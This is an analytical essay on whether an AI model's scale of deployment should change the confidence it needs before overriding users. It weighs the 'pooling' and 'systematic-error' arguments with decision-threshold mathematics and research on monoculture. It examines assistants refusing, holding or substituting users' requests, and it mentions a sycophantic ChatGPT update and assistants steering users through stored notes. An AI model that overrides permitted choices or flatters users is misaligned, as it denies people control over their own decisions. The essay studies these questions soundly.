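# Whether acting at scale should raise or lower the confidence needed before an AI overrides users

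## Overriding users, and what changes when one policy covers millions

An AI assistant overrides a user when it acts against, replaces or blocks what the user chose, for the user's own sake, based on what it infers the user wants or needs. Between people, philosophers call this paternalism and have argued about it since at least the nineteenth century. An assistant differs from a friend or a doctor because it applies one rule to everyone who uses it, possibly hundreds of millions of people. Some think this scale should make an assistant more willing to override users, because the behavior of so many users is good evidence of what people want. Others think it should make the assistant more reluctant, because one mistake in the rule harms everyone at once.

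Suppose a user tells her AI assistant at 1 a.m. on a Saturday to send her manager an angry letter of resignation. The assistant, which can read her mailbox, finds that she has twice apologized for messages she sent at night, and it predicts that she will regret this one. It can send the letter, warn her first, or refuse.

Software makers have faced a simpler version of this problem. *Gmail Labs* (2008), a post on Google's student blog, announced Mail Goggles, an optional feature that required users to solve a few simple math problems before sending a late-night email.

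### What counts as an override

The mildest step the assistant can take is to warn her. It reminds her of the earlier apologies and sends the letter if she still wants it sent. Mail Goggles went slightly further by adding a chore. A stronger step is to change the default, so that the assistant holds everything she writes after midnight until eight in the morning unless she tells it otherwise. Refusing to send the letter is stronger still. The strongest step is substitution, where the assistant sends something else instead, such as a polite request for a meeting.

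Refusal and substitution are overrides on any reading. A warning is not, because the user still makes the choice. Defaults are harder to classify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* notes that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein counts both warnings and default rules as "nudges", changes in how a choice is presented that predictably alter what people do without forbidding any option. *Position* (2026), a proposal to optimize language models for users' well-being, grants that defaults, labels and framing can steer people even when a feature is opt-in. A workable test is whether the user knows about the default and can easily undo it. If she believes a letter has been sent while it sits in a queue, the assistant has blocked her choice just as a refusal would, but less honestly.

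According to the encyclopedia, a person acts paternalistically only if she interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, without that person's consent, and solely because she believes it will do that person good. An assistant that refuses to help with a poisoning is therefore not acting paternalistically, because it is protecting someone else. In *Beneficent Intelligence*, London and Heidari (2023) class software that stops people from sending drunken emails as justified paternalism, largely because the user installs it herself, to prevent behavior she can foresee, and for a limited time. One could equally say that the software is following her earlier instruction. It is harder to judge an assistant that intervenes without being asked.

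That assistant acts on a modeled preference, meaning its estimate of what she wants, or would want on reflection, rather than what she asked for. Systems that build such estimates already exist. *Behavior Latticing* (2026) describes one that infers people's motivations from their everyday interactions and generates actions to suit those motivations. It also warns that authoritative phrasing can hide the subjective judgments behind AI outputs.

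An assistant's belief about what a user prefers can also settle a matter before the user has chosen. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested assistants on 20 scenarios where a user faced a choice. Two judges marked whether each answer told the user which option to take without explaining the trade-off. When the assistant's stored notes about the user were neutral, between 0 and 3 percent of answers did this. The effect appeared when the notes contained cues that the user liked brevity, and was strongest when the researchers had planted a preference in them. The user sees the advice but not the stored belief that produced it. This gives the user even less chance to object than an override does, though it is not quite an override because the user has not yet chosen.

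London and Heidari adapt an example from the philosopher Alan Goldman to explain when one person may override another. Two friends are talking on a subway platform, and one of them, absorbed in the conversation, steps onto the downtown train when she wants the uptown one. The other drags her off. London and Heidari think he acts rightly because four conditions hold: he knows what she would choose if she were thinking clearly, she is ignorant of a fact that would change her mind, he has no time to tell her, and being pulled by the arm is less bad for her than taking the wrong train. The resignation letter case is unlikely to meet the third condition, because an assistant can nearly always tell the user what it knows, though telling her may achieve little if she is drunk.

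John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) ties the right to intervene more directly to confidence. If someone is about to step onto a bridge known to be unsafe, and there is no time to warn him, a bystander may seize him, since he does not want to fall into the river. If there is only a danger that the bridge will give way, the bystander may only warn him, because only he can judge whether the crossing is worth the risk. Mill makes exceptions for children, the delirious, and people too excited or absorbed to think properly. A user writing an angry letter at one in the morning may or may not belong in that last group.

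### From one decision to a policy

The friend on the platform judges one woman on one evening. If he is wrong, she misses a train, and other people's friends on other platforms still make their own judgments. Copies of an assistant lack that independence because they all load the same weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model responds. Willison (2024) quotes Jason Clinton of Anthropic as saying that a Claude model's file never changes, and that every server loads the same file and runs exactly the same software. A company's standing instructions and safety filters usually also apply to everyone using a given version.

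Two users who make the same request may still get different answers, because the software picks its words partly at random and the assistant may have different notes about each of them. But the assistant uses the same rule to turn those notes into an action for both users, so similar cases get similar treatment. Deciding what to do about her letter therefore means choosing an override policy, a single rule for when to override that every copy applies to every user.

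Stopping one man from crossing Mill's unsafe bridge affects only him, but a restriction on selling poison affects murderers and honest buyers alike, because sellers can't tell them apart. Mill accepted warning labels because he thought no buyer would object to knowing what he was buying. He rejected requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase, because that would make honest purchases always expensive and sometimes impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the more general argument that if nobody can distinguish the cases where interference helps from those where it harms, and it mostly harms, then someone who judges rules by their results should want no rule that permits it.

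Suppose a million users ask for a letter like this one in a given year, and 850,000 of them would regret it by morning. A policy of refusing serves those 850,000 but thwarts the 150,000 who meant it, each of whom is a false positive, or unwarranted override. Always sending the letter is also a policy, and it avoids those false positives but fails the other 850,000 users. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), a statement about a ChatGPT update that the company withdrew because it flattered users, makes the related admission that with 500 million people using the product each week, no single default can capture every preference.

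### Errors that average out and errors that do not

Whether anyone could have avoided those 150,000 mistakes depends on where they came from, as an example with clocks shows. Suppose 10,000 homes each have a quartz clock, and each clock runs a little fast or slow independently of the others. If a typical clock is off by a minute, the average of all 10,000 will typically be off by only about 0.6 seconds, because when errors are independent, the error in their average shrinks with the square root of the number of clocks.

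*Why European Clocks Are Running 6 Minutes Late* (Laiseca, 2018) describes a different sort of error, in which millions of clocks in 25 countries fell behind in early 2018. Many oven and radio clocks keep time from the frequency of the mains supply, which is cheaper than building in a quartz crystal (Fortune, 2018). A dispute between Serbia and Kosovo had left the shared grid short of power. According to ENTSO-E (2018), the association of European grid operators, the frequency had averaged about 49.996 hertz since mid-January instead of 50. This deviation of less than one part in ten thousand added up to nearly six minutes over seven weeks. It affected all these clocks at once, so averaging ten million of them would still have given a time nearly six minutes late.

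An assistant's mistake about one user is idiosyncratic if it is independent of its mistakes about others, like the faults of the quartz clocks. It is systematic if it comes from the model, the data or the policy and so recurs across users, like the lag on the grid. Adding users shrinks the idiosyncratic part of the average error but not the systematic part. Even when idiosyncratic mistakes average out, each one still affects the user it was made about.

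The grid clocks also show why systematic error is hard to notice and sometimes easy to fix. The oven and the radio showed the same wrong time, so people could discover the error only by checking a quartz watch or a phone. The grid operators could correct all the clocks at once by restoring the lost time through the grid, but ENTSO-E pointed out that people who had reset theirs by hand would then have to do it again.

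Mill objected that overruling people rests on "general presumptions", which may be altogether wrong and which, even if right, are as likely as not to be misapplied to individual cases. A wrong presumption causes systematic errors, while misapplying a right one may cause either idiosyncratic or systematic errors. If the assistant takes every blunt writer for an angry one, it will fail blunt writers systematically, however well it does on the average user.

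### The two arguments

The case for overriding more readily at scale can be called the pooling argument, since it depends on pooling, the use of many users' behavior to infer the preferences of each. In its strongest form it runs:

1. An assistant with many users can observe what people in similar situations chose and how they felt about it afterwards. (Empirical)
2. Together with what the assistant knows about one user, this record predicts what she would want on reflection better than her own history does, and sometimes better than her request of the moment. (Empirical)
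3. The errors that remain are mostly idiosyncratic, so more users make the inferences more reliable. (Empirical)
4. A sufficient probability of being right about what a user would want on reflection justifies an override, and leaving her to a choice she will regret is a harm that counts too. (Moral)

So an assistant with many users may override in cases where an assistant with few should comply.

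The opposing case can be called the systematic-error argument:

1. Every copy applies the same policy, so one flaw in the model, the data or the rule recurs across all the users it touches. (Empirical)
2. Such a flaw is hard to detect, because users whom the assistant has overridden rarely learn what would have happened otherwise, and neither does the company. (Empirical)
3. It is hard to undo, because a company can withdraw a policy without reversing what the policy did to people in the meantime. (Empirical)
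4. Whoever imposes one rule on millions without asking them owes a stronger justification than someone who intervenes once, and harm to many people from a single source calls for more caution than the same harm from scattered sources. (Moral)

So an assistant with many users should override only when it is surer, and after more checking.

Mill would have disputed the pooling argument's second premise. He thought the most ordinary man or woman knows his or her own feelings and circumstances immeasurably better than anyone else can. But he had in mind a society that looks at people from outside. An assistant with ten years of a user's mail is not quite in that position, and it may know her better than society does but less well than she knows herself. London and Heidari expect estimates of another person's values to be poorly calibrated, meaning that their stated certainty won't match how often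 they are right, and they expect this to cause frequent mistakes.

Data can't settle the moral premises. *Positive Alignment* (2026), which argues for AI that supports human flourishing, leaves open what should happen when a system's view of someone's long-term good contradicts what that person says she wants, and who has the standing to define flourishing. A Kantian, who holds that we must always respect an adult's right to decide for herself, will reject the pooling argument's fourth premise however accurate the predictions become. Someone who simply adds up harms won't be persuaded by the systematic-error argument's fourth premise, because a thousand regrets count the same to her whether they have one cause or a thousand, so for her that argument must rest on its empirical premises.

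### Three meanings of "the confidence needed"

Both sides discuss how confident an assistant needs to be, which can mean at least three things. The first is the threshold, or bar, which is the probability of being right at which overriding becomes better than complying. It depends on how bad a wrong override is compared with a wrong compliance, so holding a letter until morning has a lower threshold than deleting it. The second is the confidence itself, the probability that the evidence supports. The third is how much evidence to gather before deciding. If two companies both put the probability at 85 percent, one after reading forty letters and the other after a trial with fifty thousand users, someone could reasonably ask the first company to gather more evidence.

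The pooling argument is mainly about confidence. Suppose the assistant must be at least 80 percent confident that a user will regret sending a letter before holding it. From her history alone, it estimates a 70 percent chance that she will. Adding other users' records raises the estimate to 85 percent, so the assistant may now hold the letter. Saying that scale "lowers the bar" is therefore imprecise, because the threshold is still 80 percent.

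The systematic-error argument is mainly about the threshold and the amount of evidence. If its moral premise is right, the threshold rises, perhaps to 90 percent, and 85 percent is no longer enough. Its empirical premises give a company reason to test longer before release wherever the threshold lies. A person could therefore accept much of both arguments, holding that pooled data improve predictions about each user and that a policy for millions still needs far more testing than a decision about one. The arguments conflict directly over the 85 percent figure. If the other users' records share a flaw, the assistant's confidence is too high, and adding more users with the same flaw will not lower it.

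## Whether the number of users moves the decision threshold

In the simplest model, the number of users does not affect the threshold. It multiplies an override policy's benefits and harms by the same factor, so a policy worth having for one user is worth having for 100 million similar users. The number matters only if one adds an assumption, for example that harm to many people at once is worse than the sum of the individual harms. Some such assumptions raise the threshold and others lower it.

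### The threshold for one user and for 100 million

Take the resignation letter again, and let p be the probability that the user would regret sending it. If she would, refusing to send it leaves her better off than complying by some amount G. If she meant it, refusing leaves her worse off by L. The expected benefit of refusing is pG − (1 − p)L, which is positive when

p > L / (G + L).

Suppose G is 2 and L is 8, in any unit of well-being. The threshold is then 8/10, or 80 percent. At 85 percent confidence, refusing has an expected benefit of 0.85 × 2 − 0.15 × 8 = 0.5. At 75 percent, the expected benefit is −0.5, so the assistant should send the letter.

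For N users in her position, the expected benefit is N × [pG − (1 − p)L]. N multiplies both terms, so it doesn't affect whether the total is above zero. With 100 million users, the policy gains 50 million units if p is 0.85 and loses 50 million if p is 0.75. At that scale, it is worth spending a great deal of money to find out which figure is right, but the expected benefit still changes sign at p = 0.8.

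*Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* credits Pauker and Kassirer with bringing this rule into medicine in 1975. A doctor who is unsure whether a patient has a disease should treat when the probability of disease exceeds H/(B + H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. The number of patients the doctor sees is not part of the formula. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* contrasts malaria, which doctors may treat even when it is not very probable because it can kill quickly, with suspected lung cancer, where they want to be nearly certain before starting chemotherapy.

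In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer added the option of ordering a test, which gives two thresholds. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower threshold, treats without testing above the upper one, and tests first in between. For an AI assistant, the easiest test is usually to ask the user whether she is sure.

Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. We want better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Philosophers now call this the argument from inductive risk. A mistake about 100 million people is surely more serious than a mistake about one, so the argument seems at first to imply that the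 decision threshold must rise with the number of users.

The threshold depends on the ratio of L to G, which stays the same because both possible mistakes grow with the number of users. Wrongly complying with 100 million users is 100 million times as serious as wrongly complying with one, and the same is true of wrongly overriding them. The threshold would rise if only the cost of overriding grew. Rudner's most dramatic example was the first atomic bomb, where he wondered how sure the scientists had to be that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction. They needed to be very sure because a disaster would have been so much worse than a delay. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied that scientists need not accept hypotheses at all, since they can assign probabilities and leave the decisions to others. An assistant can't do that, because it has to do something with the letter.

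Even in this simple model, growth can move the threshold if new users differ from old ones, because G and L are averages. Suppose L is 8 for everyone who tried the feature before release, but after release one user in a hundred has a letter that must go out that night to meet a legal deadline, and loses 500 if the assistant blocks it. The average loss from a wrong override rises to 12.92, and the threshold to about 0.87. The threshold rises because the new users' needs differ, and it would rise just as much for a thousand users with the same mixture of needs.

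### Many separate errors or one shared error

An expected gain of 50 million units can come with very different risks. If the assistant's errors are independent across users, about 15 million of the 100 million users lose 8 each and the other 85 million gain 2 each, and the total is almost certain to be within about 100,000 of 50 million. If the errors are perfectly correlated, so that the policy is either right for everyone or wrong for everyone, there is an 85 percent chance of gaining 200 million and a 15 percent chance of losing 800 million. Someone who cares only about expected value should be indifferent between the two cases, but many people would not be.

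Samuelson, in *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), recalls a bet that shows why the difference might matter. Over lunch, he offered his colleagues a coin toss in which they would win $200 or lose $100. One refused because he would feel the loss more than the gain, but said he would take 100 such bets. He would have needed only 34 wins to avoid losing money, and Stefánsson, in *Longtermism and social risk-taking*, puts the chance of an overall loss at 0.04 percent.

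Samuelson nevertheless thought his colleague had committed a "fallacy of large numbers". He proved that if someone maximizes expected utility, and would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth the series might bring him to, he must also refuse the series. Whatever happened on the first 99 tosses, he would rather skip the hundredth, so 99 tosses are better than 100. By the same reasoning, 98 are better than 99, and so on down to none. Playing 100 tosses instead of one makes an overall loss less likely, but raises the largest possible loss from $100 to $10,000.

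The theorem depends on that condition about wealth, as Samuelson warned in a footnote. *Adding Risks* (Ross 1999) showed that refusing one good bet but accepting a long series of them can be consistent with maximizing expected utility. *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion* (Whelan 2024) found that if people mind a given risk less as they get richer, a common assumption, more bets can make the offer harder to accept. In one of Whelan's calculations, a person needs $401 to accept a single bet of Samuelson's kind and $1,103 to accept eleven. Repeating a risk therefore does not always make it acceptable to a rational person.

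An override policy also differs from the colleague's 100 tosses, which were independent. If he had put all 100 bets on the same toss, he would have faced an even chance of losing $10,000, and more bets on that toss would not have made him any safer. A policy with a systematic flaw is closer to 100 bets on one toss.

The other difference is that the colleague would have kept all the winnings and paid all the losses himself. Under an override policy, the 15 million users who lose 8 receive nothing from the 85 million who gain 2. Each user has a 15 percent chance of a wrong override, however many other users there are. Samuelson made the related point that insurers reduce each owner's risk by dividing it among more owners, not simply by insuring more ships. An assistant doesn't divide risk among its users, so the law of large numbers makes the company's total predictable but doesn't make any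 user safer.

### Whose attitude to risk should count

Whether that predictable total should guide the policy depends on whose decision it is. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma distinguishes between treating a machine as standing in for its user and treating it as standing in for the designer or regulator who controls many machines. She imagines an automated rescue centre that can either save one person for certain or take a 50 percent chance of saving three. Many people would save the one, and she finds nothing irrational or immoral in that. But for a designer setting the rule for 100 independent emergencies, playing safe looks unreasonable, because it saves exactly 100 people, while gambling each time saves 150 on average and has less than a half percent chance of saving fewer than 100.

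Applied to overriding, this is an argument that scale lowers the confidence needed. A theory of risk that Stefánsson takes from the philosopher Lara Buchak can put numbers on it. The theory starts from the worst outcome and gives the chance of anything better less weight than its probability, for example by squaring it. If complying is worth zero, a wrong override −8 and a right one +2, a risk-averse assistant acting for one user would override only if −8 + p² × 10 is above zero, which requires p to be above about 0.89. Over a very large number of independent cases, the total is almost certain, so risk aversion has little effect and the threshold falls back toward 0.8. An override at 85 percent confidence is then too risky for one user but acceptable for 100 million.

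This argument depends on the outcomes being independent, which Thoma assumes in her examples. Stefánsson works out what happens without independence, using a treatment that is equally likely to lower a patient's well-being by one unit or raise it by two. A planner with the same squared weighting rejects the treatment for one patient, because its value is −0.25. For three patients whose outcomes are independent, the value is about 0.09, so the planner accepts it. If all three outcomes must be the same, the value is −0.75 and the planner rejects it.

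An assistant's errors will usually be partly shared across users. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a flaw makes the policy wrong for everyone, and that otherwise it is right for about 94 percent of users. The average confidence is still 85 percent and the expected gain is still 50 million, but the cautious planner now values the policy at about −35 million and rejects it. For a risk-averse planner, a large number of independent errors lowers the confidence threshold, but a modest chance of a common flaw is enough to undo that effect.

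Complying isn't always the cautious choice, either. Sending an angry letter at one in the morning is risky, and holding it until eight may be safer.

Philosophers disagree about whether an individual should reason in this long-run way. Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, argues that each decision belongs to a long series, and that all but the most risk-averse would want to follow expected value across the whole series. Thoma (2019), in *Risk aversion and the long run*, reaches a similar conclusion about Buchak's theory, while Wilkinson (2021), in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, replies that such arguments do not defeat risk aversion. A company is in a simpler position because it chooses the rule for every case at once and doesn't have to imagine the series.

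### Objections to harming many people together

Some people object to a shared error for a different reason. They think it is especially bad for many people to suffer together. Economists call this catastrophe aversion. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) defines it as a preference for less spread in the number of victims when the expected number stays the same. Someone with this preference would rather have 15 million victims for certain than a 15 percent chance of 100 million.

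Surveys give the preference little support. Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results from studies that asked people to choose between risks to other people's lives. Thirteen showed a preference for more spread in the number of deaths, three showed a preference for less, and three were mixed. Respondents often preferred a gamble that might save everyone to a smaller but certain loss. The answers also depend on wording. In a problem about an epidemic, 72 percent chose the certain option when the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman described the results as lives saved, and 78 percent chose the gamble when they described the same results as deaths. Most of the studies involved fewer than a thousand hypothetical deaths, so they are weak evidence of what people would think of a policy for 100 million users, and even weaker evidence of what people should think.

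Reducing the spread can also conflict with fairness. Suppose a policy harms one of two people on average. It could harm a known person for certain, which removes any chance of harming both. Or it could give each person an independent 50 percent chance of harm, which is fairer but harms both a quarter of the time. Ralph Keeney proved in 1980 that the two aims always conflict when the risks are independent, and Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich extended the analysis to correlated risks in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*. An assistant that reliably misreads blunt writers and nobody else would have a very predictable error total, but all the errors would fall on blunt writers.

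Contractualists, who hold that a rule is wrong if someone could reasonably reject it, usually compare individual complaints instead of adding them up. They disagree about when to compare them. On the ex ante view, a person's complaint depends on their prospects before anyone knows the outcome. Every user then has an expected gain of 0.5, whether the errors are shared or separate and whether there are ten users or 100 million. As long as the 15 percent figure is accurate for each user, nobody has grounds to object.

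Under the ex post view, people's complaints depend on how they actually end up. Someone who loses 8 because the assistant overrode them has a larger complaint than anyone who loses 2 because it complied. With independent errors, the chance that at least one user loses 8 is 15 percent for one user, 96 percent for twenty, and almost 100 percent for 100 million. So on a simple version of this view, scale counts against overriding, and a shared error is preferable to independent errors because it leaves an 85 percent chance that nobody loses 8. Stefánsson notes that some ex post contractualists would reject the treatment in his example even for 100 patients with independent results.

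This reasoning rules out too much. It would forbid any large policy from imposing a serious loss on anyone to spare others smaller ones, however rare the serious loss, and so would exclude many ordinary public health measures. Someone who accepts that conclusion has a principled reason to require more confidence at scale, but that reason concerns serious losses to individuals, not systematic error.

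### Harm that grows with the number of users

A more practical reason to fear many losses at once is that they can make each other worse. The US President and Vice President do not fly together because the country needs at least one of them. But a family may reasonably prefer to share a plane, since flying separately makes it more likely that somebody will be left to grieve. Rheinberger and Treich use both examples, and also cite Cass Sunstein's comparison of a one-in-a-million chance that 200 million people will die with the certainty that 200 will. The expected number of deaths is the same, but Sunstein argues that losing two-thirds of the American population would be far more than a million times as bad as losing 200 people.

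An assistant's errors could interact in this way too. If it wrongly blocks one user's rent payment to protect her from a supposed fraud, she can probably borrow from a friend. If it has blocked the friend's payments as well, she can't. Suppose each user loses an extra cN when the policy is wrong for all N of them. The threshold becomes

(L + cN) / (G + L + cN).

N no longer cancels. If c is one ten-millionth of a unit, 100 million users add 10 units to each user's loss, and the threshold rises from 0.8 to 18/20, or 0.9. If the errors were independent, only the wrongly overridden users would add to each other's losses, and the threshold would rise only to about 0.83. Harm of this kind therefore gives the systematic-error argument a sound basis even for someone risk-neutral.

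It gives the opposite argument a basis as well. Suppose a fraudster writes to millions of users, and every payment that the assistant lets through pays for more convincing messages to the rest. Complying then does a harm that grows with the number of users. If wrongly complying costs each user an extra dN, the threshold falls to L/(G + dN + L), which is 0.4 when dN is 10. When both effects are present, it is (L + cN)/(G + L + cN + dN). With c and d both at one ten-millionth, the figures are:

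| Users | Extra harm from wrong overrides only | Extra harm from wrong compliance only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 million | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 10 million | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| 100 million | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 1 billion | 0.98 | 0.07 | 0.51 |

For very large N, the original G and L hardly matter, and the threshold approaches c/(c + d). Whether scale raises or lowers the threshold then depends on which kind of mistake spreads more, and this will differ between a resignation letter and a payment to a stranger. Harm can also grow more slowly than the number of users, because a mistake that affects everybody may be noticed and corrected sooner, as happened with the slow clocks on the European grid.

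The number of users alone therefore does not justify requiring more confidence before an AI overrides them. Anyone arguing for a higher threshold has to identify a harm from overriding that compounds, and show that complying does not cause an equal one.

### Complying is also a policy

Complying with users needs justification too, because an assistant that complies with 100 million users is applying one rule to all of them. If it is 85 percent confident that each user will regret the result, complying leaves 85 million people with regrets. The rule can also contain a systematic error, such as assuming that people who sound certain have thought the matter through. The flattering ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew was too willing to go along with users, and that error affected many of them at once.

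Complying and overriding still differ in how errors arise. When an assistant complies, 100 million people have each used their own judgment, and many of their mistakes will be unrelated. An override policy replaces those judgments with one model's, which makes a shared failure more likely even if average accuracy is the same or better. This matters to anyone who prefers less variable outcomes or expects harm to compound. Users' mistakes are not fully independent, though, since millions of people may hear the same rumor about their bank on the same morning.

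Another reply is that overriding a person wrongs her in a way that benefits to others can't make up for. Someone may hold that it is worse to take a decision from an adult who meant it than to let her make her own mistake. A mild version of this view adds a further harm W to the formula each time the assistant overrides someone who meant what she asked. The threshold becomes (L + W)/(G + L + W), so a W of 10 raises it from 0.8 to 0.9, whether there is one user or many. If overriding wrongs even the users who are later glad of it, the threshold is (L + W)/(G + L), which doesn't depend on N either. With the same G and L, a W of only 2 then rules out overriding altogether.

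The strictest version holds that no total benefit could outweigh the wrong of overriding someone. Zhao's argument for following expected value does not answer this view, because he explicitly sets aside cases that involve moral constraints, including constraints on actively imposing risk. A company that overrides people is arguably imposing risk on them. But someone who holds this view should object just as firmly when an assistant overrides its only user. The view therefore supports a high threshold, or one that no evidence could meet, but not one that rises with the number of users.

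Scale may still affect who should decide. Thoma points out that designing machines from the top down gives companies or governments control over choices that people used to make separately, including some on which reasonable people differ. One user may want an assistant that steps in whenever she is probably making a mistake, while another would find this intolerable. Thoma sees a promising case for letting individuals choose through their own settings. She also admits that the cautious choices that suit each user may be almost certain to produce a worse total. Where users' choices do not affect one another, as with most letters, it is hard to see why the company's interest in the total should prevail over a user's known wishes about her own risks.

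### When other assistants share the same model

So far L has been fixed at 8, but the harm from a wrong override depends partly on what the user can do next. If she can open another assistant and send her letter from there, she loses a few minutes. If every assistant runs on the same model, or on models with the same flaw, she may not find one that will send it.

Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture, and most of their work is about hiring. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) reports that over 60 percent of Fortune 100 companies and eight of the ten largest US federal agencies used the same résumé-screening service. In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Bommasani and colleagues study outcome homogenization, in which the same people get bad results from every decision-maker. They suspected that sharing components such as training data or models would cause it. Their results for models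 built on a shared foundation model were mixed and depended considerably on how the model was adapted. Two assistants built on one base model may therefore refuse different users.

Separately developed models may also fail together. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) finds that language models have correlated biases, which shut some groups of applicants out of every job more often than other groups. But *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that whether models agree too much depends on how much agreement one expects from independent models and on which models and questions one compares. If every assistant refuses to send money to an obvious fraudster, for example, they may agree because they are all right.

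In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), Hedden and Raghavan argue that the usual complaint about exclusion fails in hiring, because with 100 candidates and 90 jobs, ten people end up without work however many algorithms the employers use. But they concede that if each firm hires everyone above a fixed score, a candidate does better when the firms use different algorithms. Overrides are much more like this second case, because refusing one user's request does not free a place for another's. If five assistants each wrongly refuse 15 percent of the users who mean what they ask, all five refuse about one such user in 13,000 when their errors are independent, but 15 percent when they share a model.

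Access to other assistants also makes correct overrides less effective. If each of the five correctly refuses 85 percent of users who would regret their request, such a user who tries all five has a 56 percent chance of finding one that complies. This reduces G as well as L, but it probably reduces L more, because someone who means what she asks is more likely to keep trying than someone acting on impulse. A wrong override would then do her little harm, and the threshold would be lower. If the assistants share a model, she loses that option and the threshold rises again. The relevant number here is the share of a user's alternatives that depend on one model. An assistant with 100 million users and many independent rivals may need less confidence than one with a million users and no rivals.

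Sharing a model can make decisions worse overall even when the model works properly. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) analyze firms that each choose between a private algorithm and a more accurate public one. Each firm may do better with the public algorithm whatever the others do, yet the firms may hire better people overall if they all use their private ones. With a shared ranking, the second firm to hire takes the next name on the first firm's list, while a separate ranking would have added new information. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a single system could combine many algorithms and do at least as well, though they are unsure whether this is practical. They also think a single algorithm might make discrimination easier to find.

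A company could avoid some of the danger without waiting for competitors. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) notes that many tasks allow several equally accurate models that give different results for particular people. A company could run a few of these models side by side, so that a flaw in one would affect only some of its users. It could also let users refused by one model get a second opinion from another. But if two people tried to send the same letter and only one succeeded at the first attempt, the company would have to explain why to both of them.

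## What data pooled from many users can establish about one user

Data from many users can show very precisely what the average user wants, but they are a weaker guide to what one user wants. After the first hundred users or so, adding more hardly improves the guess about that one user. More data also can't remove a bias in who supplied the answers or in how a company combined them. The reported margin of error shrinks anyway, so a company with biased data grows more confident without becoming more accurate.

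### Guessing about a user with little history

Suppose each user has a preference strength that is positive if, on reflection, she would want her resignation letter held overnight and negative if she would rather it went out. Across users, preference strength follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, so most users would want the letter held but many would not. The assistant sees only rough signs of a user's preference strength, such as what she wrote the morning after sending a similar letter, and a single sign is typically off by 2.

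If the assistant has one sign from each of n users, its estimate of the mean is typically off by √(5/n), where 5 is the variance between users (1) plus the variance of the noise (4). The error is about 0.22 with 100 users, 0.022 with 10,000 and 0.002 with a million. This square-root rule, which also applied to the quartz clocks, is the main statistical basis for the pooling argument.

The mean then helps the assistant guess about someone it has barely met. With k signs from one user, the best estimate of her preference strength is

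w × (her own average) + (1 − w) × (the mean of all users), where w = k/(k + 4).

The 4 is the variance of the noise divided by the variance between users. Statisticians call this method shrinkage because it pulls an estimate based on little evidence toward the mean.

| Signs from this user | Weight on her own history | Typical error, her history alone | Typical error with pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
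| 0 | 0 | no estimate | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 2.00 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 36 | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Pooling more than halves the error for a user with one sign but makes almost no difference for a user with 100. The pooling argument's second premise, that other people's records improve on a user's own history, holds in this model, but mainly for newcomers. If an assistant has ten years of someone's mail, other people's records can add little to what it knows about her on matters that come up often. But few people resign often, so even a long-time user may be like a newcomer when the assistant handles her resignation letter.

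### How much users differ

If the assistant has unlimited data on everyone else and none on this user, it knows that the mean is exactly 0.5 but not whether she would want the letter sent. A normal variable with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1 is above zero 69.1 percent of the time, so the evidence can justify at most 69.1 percent confidence that she would. That is not enough for an override with a threshold of 0.8. One sign from each of only 100 users would already justify 68.7 percent confidence, so growing from 100 users to 100 million adds less than half a percentage point.

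Evidence about the user herself can change the assistant's confidence much more. Four signs averaging 1 raise it to 86 percent, while four averaging zero lower it to 64 percent.

A defender of the pooling argument can reasonably reply that a company with 100 million users can compare this user with people in the same job who wrote at the same hour in the same tone, rather than rely on a single mean. If such features explain half of the variance in preference strength, the standard deviation among similar users falls to 0.71. The assistant can then reach 80 percent confidence about roughly 45 percent of users, those in groups with a mean above about 0.6. A company with a thousand users would have too few people in each group to do this. But the features are themselves data on the user, and adding more users can't reduce the variance that the features leave unexplained.

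Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, proved that even a large experiment generally can't reveal how many people an override harms, because nobody sees what would have happened to the same person under the other policy. Suppose a company holds the letters of a randomly chosen half of its users and sends everyone else's at once. A week later, 80 percent of the users whose letters were held are content, compared with 60 percent of the others. Holding the letters could have helped 20 percent of users and harmed nobody, or it could have helped 40 percent and harmed 20 percent, and the data would be the same.

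Knowing more about the users narrows the range. For example, the same totals could come from two groups of equal size. Holding the letter could raise the share who were content from 30 to 95 percent among people who had never resigned before, and lower it from 90 to 65 percent among people who had. The policy would then have harmed at least a quarter of the second group and, by Kallus's bounds, between 12.5 and 20 percent of all users, which the average improvement of 20 points does not reveal. The company could keep the policy for first-time resigners and drop it for the rest.

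### Learning from users who differ

Pooled data can still help an assistant learn about an individual user. The assistant can use other people's choices to find out which considerations matter, and the user's own choices to find out how much each one matters to her.

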